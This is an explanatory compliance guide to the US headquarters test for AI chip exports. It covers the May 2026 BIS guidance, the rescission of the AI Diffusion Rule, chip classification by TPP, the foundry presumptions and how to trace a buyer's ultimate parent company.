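# Complying with the US headquarters test for AI chip exports after the May 2026 guidance

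## What the May 2026 guidance says and where it came from

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. On 31 May 2026, BIS published short guidance explaining that sellers of AI chips need an export license whenever the buyer, or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership), has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies wherever the buyer is located, so it covers sales to a data center in Malaysia owned by a Chinese group.

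This headquarters test dates from November 2023, but by 2026 sellers were unsure whether it still applied to the most powerful chips. BIS had made it part of a much larger regulation in January 2025, then announced four months later that it would not enforce that regulation.

### How US export controls work

BIS's controls are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Each controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that identifies which controls apply. For some combinations of item, destination, recipient and use, the EAR impose a license requirement, which means the seller must apply to BIS and wait for permission before shipping. License exceptions allow a seller to ship without applying if the transaction meets certain conditions. When a seller does apply, BIS can grant the license, refuse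 it or attach conditions. A separate set of provisions, the license review policy, governs how BIS decides. Under a presumption of denial, for instance, BIS refuses unless the applicant overcomes the presumption.

The rules apply to "advanced computing items". ECCN 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers computers and related hardware that contain them. Some servers and components already fall under another ECCN, such as 5A002, which covers certain products with encryption. BIS created ".z" entries within these ECCNs for items that contain AI chips. BIS also grades the chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, and by TPP per unit of chip area. The most powerful chips fall under 3A090.a, and a weaker tier falls under 3A090.b. Much of the confusion that BIS tried to clear up in 2026 concerned only the ".a" items.

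An export is ordinarily a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The controls therefore stay with the goods after the first sale. A Malaysian distributor that sells its stock of AI servers to another company in Malaysia is making an in-country transfer and may need a US license. By contrast, the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had held since 2009 that the EAR did not cover renting out computing power to a remote customer, a position that BIS narrowed in November 2026.

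The foreign direct product rule lets BIS regulate a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia, even if the chip never enters the United States. The version of the rule for advanced computing is in § 734.9(h) of the EAR. Under it, a foreign-made chip in the listed ECCNs is subject to the EAR if the chip, the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software. Leading chip factories depend on American design software and manufacturing equipment, so in practice the rule covers their AI chips.

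BIS has also widened the geographic reach of the foreign direct product rule over time. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applied the rule to chips bound for a list of countries of concern. It also covered chips bound for anywhere in the world if the purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user was a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended the reach worldwide for every buyer. BIS kept that reach when it rescinded most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, a step that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as a major development.

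Suppose a dealer ships AI servers from Taiwan to a data-center company in Johor, Malaysia, whose parent is headquartered in Shanghai. Under a control based on destination, the dealer needs a license only if Malaysia is on the list of restricted destinations, regardless of who owns the company. Under a control based on the recipient, the dealer needs a license because the parent is in Shanghai, and would need one even if the servers were going to Osaka or Frankfurt. The dealer would not need one if a Malaysian bank owned the company instead.

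A destination control is easy to apply because the address is on the shipping documents, but a Chinese group can get around it by building its data center abroad. A recipient control closes that route, though the seller then needs ownership information that no shipping document contains.

### From the 2023 rule to the 2026 guidance

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, when it required sellers to get a license to ship them to China or Macau. Because the rule was based on destination, Chinese companies could still buy the same chips for use elsewhere. A year later BIS added the headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023 in § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries from setting up cloud or data servers in third countries and continuing to train their AI models there. The regulation gave the example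 of a cloud or data server provider headquartered in China with machines elsewhere.

The arms-embargoed countries are listed in the EAR as Country Group D:5. The group includes China, which for export-control purposes includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so BIS always names it separately.

The 2023 rule combined a destination-based control with a headquarters test. BIS extended the destination-based license requirement from China and Macau to every country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in Groups A:5 or A:6, whose members get more favorable treatment. The three D groups list countries over national security, missile proliferation and arms embargoes, respectively. The headquarters test covered all other destinations, including close US allies. Under the two controls together, a company with a Chinese parent needed a license or a license exception to receive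 these chips anywhere outside the United States. A company with a Malaysian or Japanese parent could still receive them in Malaysia or Japan without either.

The headquarters test also depended on what the seller knew. Under § 744.23 as it stood in 2024, BIS required a license when the seller had "knowledge" that the item was going to such a company. The EAR defines knowledge as actual knowledge of a fact or awareness of a high probability that it is true. From November 2023 on, a dealer needed a license to ship to a buyer in Johor if it knew the buyer's parent was in Shanghai or ignored strong signs that it was.

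In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers and created a worldwide license requirement for ".a" items, with exceptions for favored countries and companies. Because the requirement was worldwide, a seller no longer had to know where a buyer's parent was headquartered to know that it applied. BIS therefore moved the ".a" items from § 744.23 to the new worldwide requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). The law firm Baker McKenzie describes this as converting an end-user control into a pure destination control. The ".b" items stayed in § 744.23, where the headquarters test still applied to them, as the National Law Review noted at the time.

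The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on publication, but BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of its changes, which set the compliance date at 15 May 2025. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), reported that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. It also said that BIS planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and that a replacement rule would follow. Until BIS published the rescission regulation, the rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced.

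This non-enforcement policy changed nothing for ".b" items. For ".a" items, the only provision that now required a license for the Johor sale was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had just promised not to enforce. The press release made no exception for buyers with Chinese parent companies. On a literal reading, a dealer could sell the company in Johor the stronger chips without a license but still needed one for the weaker chips. It is hard to believe that BIS intended this, especially since the same press release announced new guidance on the risks of letting Chinese AI models train on US chips. Still, the law firm Crowell & Moring reports that the announcement left the trade uncertain whether BIS had also suspended the older control.

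The uncertainty lasted a year. It grew on 12 May 2026, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was a "rule" that BIS should have submitted to Congress. BIS published its guidance on Sunday, 31 May. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) calls this a rare weekend release.

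BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and describes the headquarters requirement as existing law. It also added license requirements for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, and for chips going to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

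### The guidance, paragraph by paragraph

BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) "to clarify" that exports of advanced computing items need a license when the recipient is headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or has an ultimate parent there, even if the recipient is located elsewhere. BIS amended no regulation and claimed to create no new duty. It did not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company". According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the change for sellers is that they cannot rely on the recipient's location alone to determine whether a sale needs a license. A dealer who had been checking only that the servers were going to Singapore or Malaysia now had to check who owned the customer.

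The next paragraph of the guidance gives a short regulatory history, covering the November 2023 requirement, the transfer of the ".a" items into § 742.6 in January 2025, and the May 2025 announcement. It describes that announcement more narrowly than the 2025 press release did. In the press release, Kessler's instruction not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was unqualified. In the guidance, BIS recalls having announced that it would not enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements". On that description, the promise never covered anything in the AI Diffusion Rule that merely carried over an older requirement.

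BIS listed ".a", ".b" and related ".z" items as the advanced computing items that the 2023 requirement had covered, but framed the question it was answering around ".a" items only. Some readers wondered whether the guidance covered whole servers. BIS replied in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated on 17 June, that the guidance applies to 3A090.a chips and to all other advanced computing items that contain them, including 4A090.a computers and the corresponding ".z" items. The ".b" items did not need this clarification because their headquarters test had stayed in § 744.23 throughout. Baker McKenzie notes that the same licensing requirement applies to them, although BIS did not say so explicitly.

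The third paragraph is the core of the document. BIS reports having received questions about whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for ".a" items, and replies, "The answer is yes." It says § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) still requires a license for all destinations outside the United States when the items are for a company that meets the headquarters test. BIS's reason is that the requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so a policy of not enforcing that rule does not affect it.

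The problem with this reason is that BIS cites a provision it had rewritten in the AI Diffusion Rule. That provision covered buyers with Chinese parents only because it covered all buyers. In effect, BIS would keep ignoring the worldwide requirement for a Malaysian-owned company in Johor but enforce it for a Chinese-owned company next door. This is coherent as enforcement policy. From 15 May 2025 the text of the EAR required a license for both sales, so a seller who shipped without one was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce the requirement, and BIS could say how far that promise went. It is less convincing as an account of what BIS had told sellers a year earlier, and whether a gap existed in the meantime is still disputed.

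The guidance rests the requirement on § 742.6 and does not repeat the 2023 test's condition that the seller have knowledge of where the goods were going. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, BIS could therefore pursue shipments to these companies on a strict-liability basis, meaning it would not have to prove that the seller knew of the Chinese parent.

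The paragraph ends with an instruction for exporters to continue to apply for licenses for these sales unless they can use one of the license exceptions named in § 740.2(a)(9)(ii). That section lists the few exceptions that remain available for these items when the recipient meets the headquarters test, wherever it is located, but does not itself grant them. The list BIS wrote in the AI Diffusion Rule included exceptions for certain temporary shipments, for replacement parts and for the US government, each with its own conditions.

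The reference to license exceptions gave a seller very little help with an ordinary commercial sale of data-center chips to a buyer with a Chinese parent. One listed exception, for companies that manufacture advanced chips and servers, excludes consignees with headquarters or ultimate parents in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Another, Notified Advanced Computing, covers those consignees if the seller notifies BIS at least 25 days ahead, but it excludes 3A090.a items designed or marketed for data centers, which are the chips that a data-center company in Johor would want.

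The fourth paragraph covers companies that already have the chips. "Until further notice", the guidance does not require "bona fide operators of data centers" to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of advanced computing items, provided their activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR. BIS needed such a sentence because it claims the license requirement never lapsed. If that is right, some of the chips already running in Chinese-owned data centers outside China arrived without a required license. The EAR's General Prohibition 10 forbids dealing with an item, even by using or servicing it, while knowing that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. Baker McKenzie reads the sentence about operators as apparent relief from that prohibition.

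However, the relief covers only four listed activities, which do not include buying more chips, and BIS can withdraw it at any time. It applies to operators, so it does not help the dealer who made the original sale. Rosenbaum and Levitt, as well as Baker McKenzie, point out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators".

The last paragraph of the guidance consists of two cross-references. One is to § 764.5 of the EAR, which covers voluntary self-disclosure, the procedure by which a company reports its own suspected violations to BIS in the hope of more lenient treatment. BIS did not tell companies to disclose anything, but including this reference in a document about a requirement that supposedly never lapsed suggests that it expected some sellers to find past violations in their records. Crowell & Moring advised companies assessing possible past non-compliance to consider whether they were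 eligible for voluntary self-disclosure.

The other cross-reference is to part 748, on how to apply for a license. BIS did not say in the guidance how it would decide those applications. The presumption of denial comes from the licensing rules, not the guidance. BIS adopted it for buyers with Chinese parent companies in the 2023 rule, and in January 2026 it stated that it was maintaining the presumption for such buyers located outside Country Group D:5 and Macau (Federal Register, 2026).

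## Deciding whether a sale needs a license

A seller needs to establish whether the item is an advanced computing item, whether its destination requires a license, and whether the company it is for has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. An item outside the relevant ECCNs needs no license under these controls. For an item within those ECCNs, either the destination or the location of the company's headquarters or ultimate parent can be enough to require a license.

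A datasheet identifies the item and a shipping address shows where it is going, but finding out who owns the buyer usually takes research. Until November 2026, a seller could consider destination and ownership separately, but the November 2026 rule links the two in five countries. A sale there is exempt from the license requirement only if the buyer is headquartered in the United States or has a US parent.

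A sale that passes all three checks can still need a license under other parts of the EAR. For example, BIS names some companies on its Entity List, and the new § 744.24 covers chips going to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered customers.

### Is the item covered?

BIS grades a chip by its total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a neural network. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, typically 4, 8 or 16 bits. The formula includes the 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The TOPS or TFLOPS figure on a datasheet already includes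 this doubling, so a seller can usually multiply that figure by the bit length.

Manufacturers often advertise a rate that assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping some of the zeros in the data. BIS counts the rate without sparsity, called the dense rate, which for many Nvidia chips is half the advertised one. A chip also has a different rate for each number format, and the seller must use whichever gives the highest TPP. Different formats often give the same TPP. For example, a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers has the same TPP for both.

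The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. Only silicon made with non-planar transistors counts toward that area, which in practice means logic made on processes of about 16 nanometers or smaller. BIS added this measure in 2023 so that buyers could not get around the TPP threshold by combining many small, efficient chips. There are two ways into each tier:

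| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

Here is the arithmetic for five data-center chips, using the manufacturers' dense rates:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second × bits | TPP | Performance density | Entry |
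|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | Not needed | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 × 16 | 20,918 | Not needed | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | Not needed | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia L40 | 362 × 8 | 2,896 | 2,896 ÷ 609 = 4.8 | 3A090.b |
| Nvidia L4 | 242.5 × 8 | 1,940 | 1,940 ÷ 294 = 6.6 | 3A090.a |

The results for the H200 and MI325X agree with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which gives both as examples of chips with a TPP below 21,000. The MI325X is less than half a percent below that threshold. The L4 has a lower TPP than the L40 but belongs in the higher tier because its die is less than half the size, which gives it a higher performance density.

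Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt from both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800. This exempts most gaming cards, but not Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,285 and is therefore a 3A090.a item.

A server's tier depends on the chips inside it. If any one chip meets the 3A090.a thresholds, the server is an ".a" item. The seller does not add the chips' performance together, so a machine with eight L40s is a ".b" item even though their combined TPP is 23,168. The eCFR's *Regional stability* (§ 742.6, as of 8 June 2026) divides the ".z" entries the same way, grouping 5A992.z.1 with the ".a" items and 5A992.z.2 with the ".b" items. A dealer normally gets the ECCN from the manufacturer but should check that it includes the full subparagraph, since "5A992.z" alone does not give the tier.

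The same section also covers software and technology for these items, so sending design files abroad can also need a license. It does not cover "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside AI processors, has its own entry, 3A090.c. In June 2026 BIS required a license under § 742.6 to ship that memory on its own to Macau or Country Group D:5, but did not include it in the worldwide requirement for ".a" items.

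### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The answers about destination and ownership depend on which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule remained after 19 November 2026. BIS rescinded the rule's central provision, the worldwide license requirement for ".a" items. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also removed several license exceptions and ECCN 4E091, the entry for AI model weights (the learned numbers in a trained model). Companies had never had to comply with the controls on weights in practice.

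The repeal gives sellers more legal certainty for sales to most of the world. In July 2026, a dealer who shipped H200 servers to a Swiss-owned company in Zurich without a license or license exception was violating the EAR as written and relying on BIS's promise not to enforce them. By December, the EAR no longer required a license for that sale.

License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, one of two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that survived, is for companies that make chips and servers. Shipments to Malaysia and Thailand now need a license, but a server factory there may be able to use this exception if it has no parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau and meets the other conditions.

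The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Malaysia was not on the 2023 version's list of countries. If BIS had restored that list unchanged, many Taiwanese-made chips sold to Malaysian-owned companies would have fallen outside the rule, and the new license requirement for Malaysia would have applied to far fewer chips.

### Does the destination require a license?

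BIS now requires a license for two sets of destinations. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS has restored the older requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The 2023 exclusion exempted countries that were also in Group A:5 or A:6, such as Israel, which is in both D:4 and A:6. A seller should check that this exclusion still applies before relying on it.

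The other set is new and consists of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips sold there are more likely to end up with someone who could not have bought them directly. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also says that countries that tolerate evasion may face new license requirements, among other consequences. A seller with a long delivery schedule should therefore check the list before every shipment, because a country may be added after the contract is signed but before the last servers ship.

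The requirement applies to shipments within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A distributor with H200 servers in a Singapore warehouse needs a license to sell them to a Singaporean company in Singapore or send them to a Malaysian company in Johor. This is true even if the distributor imported the servers lawfully before 19 November, because the new sale is a separate in-country transfer or reexport with its own license requirement.

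It is less clear how far the requirement covers ".b" items. BIS's November 2026 rule refers to "advanced SI items" and cites § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1) for the five-country requirement. "SI" stands for super intelligence and replaces "AI" because of an executive order. In the June 2026 version of that section, paragraph (A) listed only ".a" items, and ".b" items were in paragraph (B). A seller of L40 cards should check which items the amended paragraph lists before deciding whether a sale to Thailand needs a license.

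#### The exclusion for US-headquartered buyers

BIS does not require a license under the five-country requirement for chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided certain reporting requirements are met. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centers in Malaysia without waiting for a license, but a Malaysian competitor buying the same servers for use there must get one first.

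According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion depends on the ultimate consignee or end user, and the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file the report. On that wording, a sale through a Singaporean distributor could still qualify if the servers end up with an American company, but the sellers in the chain should agree on who will report. BIS has made the report a condition of the exclusion, so a seller that fails to file it may have made an unlicensed shipment. The seller should also keep evidence of the American parent, because the exclusion depends on it.

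The exclusion lifts only the license requirement for those five destinations. A company with its head office in California and an ultimate parent in Shenzhen seems to meet the first half of the exclusion, because it is headquartered in the United States. But it also meets the headquarters test because of its parent, so a seller would still need a license to ship to its Malaysian data center.

#### Shipments already under way

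A savings clause may let goods in transit on 19 November 2026 finish their journey under the old rules. Morrison Foerster describes it as a conditional 30-day clause for shipments en route. BIS's savings clauses usually require the goods to have been aboard a carrier, under an actual order, on the day the rule took effect. Servers still in a warehouse would not normally qualify, even with a signed contract.

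Thirty days from the effective date is 19 December 2026, so a dealer with a container at sea should check the clause's exact deadline and keep transport documents showing when the container left. Savings clauses preserve whatever eligibility a shipment had under the old rules. BIS would have allowed a shipment to a Malaysian-owned company without a license in October, so the clause is useful for that shipment. It is unlikely to help with a shipment to a Chinese-owned company, because BIS's position is that such a shipment needed a license all along.

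### Who is the item for?

Outside the listed destinations, the headquarters test decides whether a sale needs a license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) stresses that the test covers foreign subsidiaries. The seller therefore has to trace the chain of ownership to the ultimate parent company.

A sale can need a license even when the company that takes delivery does not meet the headquarters test. Hogan Lovells describes the requirement as applying to items destined "to or for" an entity that meets the test. If a Japanese contractor receives a rack of servers in Osaka and installs it for the local subsidiary of a Shanghai company, the servers go to the contractor but are for the subsidiary. A seller who checked only the contractor's owners would miss the license requirement.

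The headquarters test remained in effect after the repeal. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS says that "at present" a license is required for advanced chips going to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Country Group D:5 or Macau. It calls the new control on remote access a logical extension of that requirement. But BIS does not give the requirement's paragraph number there, and for ".a" items the paragraph determines what BIS has to prove against a seller.

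The headquarters test could now be in either § 742.6 or § 744.23(a)(3), where it began. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the only basis for applying it to ".a" items was § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which BIS cited in the May 2026 guidance. That paragraph covered Chinese-owned buyers only through the worldwide requirement, which BIS has now repealed, so the test remains in § 742.6 only if BIS expressly wrote it in.

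The headquarters test is more likely to be back in § 744.23 than still in § 742.6. BIS says it is rescinding the worldwide requirement "and other regulatory changes" that the AI Diffusion Rule made, and one of those changes was moving the ".a" items out of § 744.23. The restored requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 also fits the 2023 arrangement, which paired a destination control in § 742.6 with a headquarters test in § 744.23. However, BIS kept some of what the AI Diffusion Rule introduced, and it could have kept the headquarters test in § 742.6 by giving it its own subparagraph.

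This is an inference from BIS's description of the rule, and the operative wording of the two sections overrides it. A seller should read both sections as amended before citing either in a license application or relying on a defense that only one of them allows.

### Does the seller have to know about the parent?

Suppose a dealer sells H200 servers to a company in Osaka. The ownership documents end at a holding company in Singapore, and nothing about the sale looks odd. A year later it emerges that a Shenzhen group owned the holding company through nominees. If the headquarters test applies on a strict-liability basis, the dealer has broken the EAR even though it had no way of knowing this, but it has not if the test requires knowledge.

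Strict liability applies to civil penalties, so a seller can face one even for an honest mistake about ownership. Such a mistake would not support a criminal conviction, which requires a willful violation.

Hogan Lovells read § 742.6 as imposing strict liability, and the wording supports this. The eCFR text of June 2026 required a license to send ".a" items anywhere in the world, with no condition about what the seller knew.

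Under that wording, the violation was shipping an ".a" item without a license or license exception. The buyer's parent company mattered mainly because the non-enforcement policy did not cover companies that met the headquarters test, as *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. The dealer with the hidden Shenzhen parent would have been relying on a policy that turned out not to cover the sale. BIS did not say in the guidance whether it would make allowance for an honest mistake about whether the policy applied.

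A reader could take Hogan Lovells's broadly worded warning to cover ".b" items as well. The headquarters test for those items had stayed in § 744.23, so the knowledge condition should have continued to apply outside the countries that § 742.6 listed for them.

For sales since 19 November 2026, the liability standard depends on which section now contains the headquarters test. If BIS returned the ".a" items to § 744.23(a)(3) on the 2023 terms, which is the likelier reading, a seller is liable under the test only if it had knowledge. If BIS wrote the test into § 742.6 without a knowledge condition, strict liability continues. Until a seller has confirmed the wording, the safe course is to assume strict liability. A later amendment would not ordinarily change the standard for a sale made in July 2026, because that standard depends on the text in force when the goods moved.

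A knowledge standard gives sellers only limited protection anyway. In the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer that awareness from a seller's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. The standard protects a dealer who investigated the Osaka company and was deceived, but gives little protection to one who saw a Shenzhen address on the invoice and did not ask about it. BIS also says in the November 2026 rule that, to comply with the new § 744.24, chip exporters must do "robust due diligence" on customers, including on direct or indirect ownership from Country Group D:5 or Macau. That work will give a seller most of what it needs for the headquarters test, and a seller who skips it will find it harder to argue that it could not have known.

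The standard now matters much less in the five new countries. A seller of ".a" chips to Malaysia needs a license regardless of what it knows about a Chinese parent, because the destination alone triggers the requirement. The serious mistake there is wrongly believing that the buyer is American-owned. A hidden Chinese parent matters most for sales to countries like Japan and Germany, where nothing else would require a license.

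### When a foundry has to presume that a chip is covered

The analysis so far depends on the seller knowing what the chip is. A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, may not know. It receives a design file from a customer and cannot easily tell whether the chip will run a router or train an AI model. The same is true of outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test finished chips.

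BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which is separate from the AI Diffusion Rule, requires foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a 3A090.a item designed or marketed for data centers, unless they can overcome the presumption in one of the permitted ways. Presuming that the chip is for data centers removes the exemption for weaker chips sold for other purposes. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that the presumption applies to logic chips made on processes of 16 or 14 nanometers and below. That range includes many chips that have nothing to do with AI.

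Until November 2026 there were three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer was "approved" or "authorized", meaning that BIS had put it on a list or that it met criteria in the regulations.
- The foundry verified the chip itself.
- A packager approved by BIS packaged the chip and confirmed that it had fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.

Transistor count works as a rough substitute for TPP because large AI processors need many transistors, and a packager can estimate the count without knowing what the chip is for. 이 reports that smaller design companies without approved status were the main users of the verification routes. Six of the 24 approved packagers worldwide were South Korean, including Samsung Electronics.

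The November 2026 rule closes both verification routes to designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These companies can use only the approved or authorized route. The rule reportedly targets Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia that split a design into chips below the transistor limit and had them made in South Korea or Taiwan.

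The change also affects companies that are doing nothing of the kind. For example, a start-up in Penang, Malaysia, might design a 12-nanometer networking chip with 5 billion transistors and have it made in Taiwan. In October, an approved packager could count the transistors and ship the chips back to Penang. Since 19 November, the foundry and the packager must treat the chip as a data-center AI processor regardless of the count, unless the start-up becomes an approved or authorized designer. Sending such a processor to Malaysia requires a license.

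The presumption determines only how the chip is classified. Whether a presumed 3A090.a chip needs a license should depend on its destination and recipient, as with any other 3A090.a chip, now that BIS has repealed the worldwide requirement. If the Penang start-up had the packager send its chips directly to a German-owned customer in Munich, neither the destination nor the customer would make a license necessary.

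### One server, four buyers

In this example, a dealer in Taiwan ships a server with eight H200 chips to Malaysia. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the server is an ".a" item. None of the buyers is on the Entity List, none will rent out enough computing power to trigger § 744.24, and no license exception applies.

| Buyer in Malaysia | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a US company | License required on paper, but BIS was not enforcing the requirement | No license, if the reporting conditions are met |
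| Malaysian company with no foreign parent | License required on paper, but BIS was not enforcing the requirement | License required because of the destination |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | License required and enforced | License required because of the destination and the headquarters test |
| Singapore company with a Chinese ultimate parent | License required and enforced | License required because of the destination and the headquarters test |

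The Malaysian company's position changed most. In July the dealer could ship to it after satisfying itself that there was no Chinese parent. In December the dealer has to apply to BIS even if there is no Chinese parent. The American subsidiary was free to receive the server on both dates, but the dealer now has to file a report and document the American parent.

Sales to the two Chinese-owned buyers need a license on both dates, although for different reasons. A dealer is most likely to make a mistake with the Singapore company, because its own headquarters is outside Country Group D:5 and Macau. In July, a dealer who checked only that headquarters would have shipped without a license and, on Hogan Lovells' reading, been strictly liable for doing so. In December, the dealer would have to apply even without having found the Chinese parent. Finding the parent still matters, because BIS reviews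 applications for Chinese-owned buyers more strictly, and an application that left the parent out would mislead the agency.

If the dealer instead ships the same server to Osaka in December, it can sell to the American subsidiary or a Japanese company without a license or a report. It still needs a license to sell to the Chinese subsidiary, but now only because of the headquarters test. It also needs one for the Singapore company if it knows about that company's parent. If the dealer investigated properly but didn't discover the parent, whether it needs a license depends on whether the test is back in § 744.23 with its knowledge condition.

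## Tracing a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent

To apply the headquarters test, a seller has to identify the buyer's ultimate parent and determine where both companies are headquartered. Corporate registries and annual reports usually show who the parent is. Determining where a company is headquartered takes more judgment, because BIS doesn't define "headquartered".

### What BIS means by the two terms

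Six weeks after the headquarters test took effect, BIS answered exporters' questions in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023). The answers repeatedly use "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" without defining either term, and the May 2026 guidance doesn't define them either.

BIS normally puts quotation marks around terms that the EAR defines. The preamble to the November 2026 rule has them around "knowledge" and "commercial recommender systems" but not around "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company". That suggests the last two terms have their ordinary meaning, though BIS doesn't always follow the convention. The EAR's general definitions are in part 772, which the November rule amended, so a seller with a close case should check the amended part first.

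The FAQs show that a company can be located in one country and headquartered in another, as in their example of a company "located in China but headquartered in the U.S." According to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence*, later BIS guidance on chips that Chinese companies develop or make treats being located in China, being headquartered there and having an ultimate parent headquartered there as three separate grounds for concern. A Singapore address therefore doesn't exempt a Chinese group from the headquarters test.

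In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), a case about which courts can hear a lawsuit, the US Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. This is normally the headquarters, unless the headquarters is merely an office where the board meets. BIS doesn't have to follow *Hertz*, but the decision is a sensible guide to how a US official or judge might read "headquarters".

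Under that approach, the best evidence is where the chief executive, the finance chief and their staff work. The principal office named in a company's stock-exchange filings is also good evidence, because the company is legally required to state it accurately. Place of incorporation is weak evidence on its own, since a company can incorporate where it has no staff.

Voting control is the useful evidence for identifying a customer's ultimate parent. US merger-notification rules define an "ultimate parent entity" as one that no other entity controls. For a corporation, control means holding at least half of the voting shares or having a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. BIS has not adopted this definition, but a seller can use it as a reasoned basis for deciding which company is the ultimate parent.

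The exporter also needs to check the list of countries if the parent is somewhere less obvious than China. Country Group D:5 copies the State Department's list of arms-embargoed countries, and under a footnote to D:5, the State Department's list prevails if the two differ. In December 2023, for example, BIS's table still included Cyprus, although the State Department had suspended its embargo policy toward Cyprus for a year.

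### Structures that are hard to classify

Many large Chinese technology groups have a Cayman Islands parent company listed in New York or Hong Kong. The parent often has only a registered address in the Cayman Islands. If executives run the group from Hangzhou, a seller should treat the Cayman company as headquartered in China. Any other reading would exempt much of China's internet industry from a test that BIS wrote with Chinese cloud providers in mind. A foreign company that files annual reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must give the address of its principal executive offices on the cover, which is often enough to identify its headquarters.

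Some Chinese groups also control companies through contracts instead of shares. These contracts don't appear in a share register, so the seller has to ask whether any agreement gives an outsider the right to direct the buyer or take its profits.

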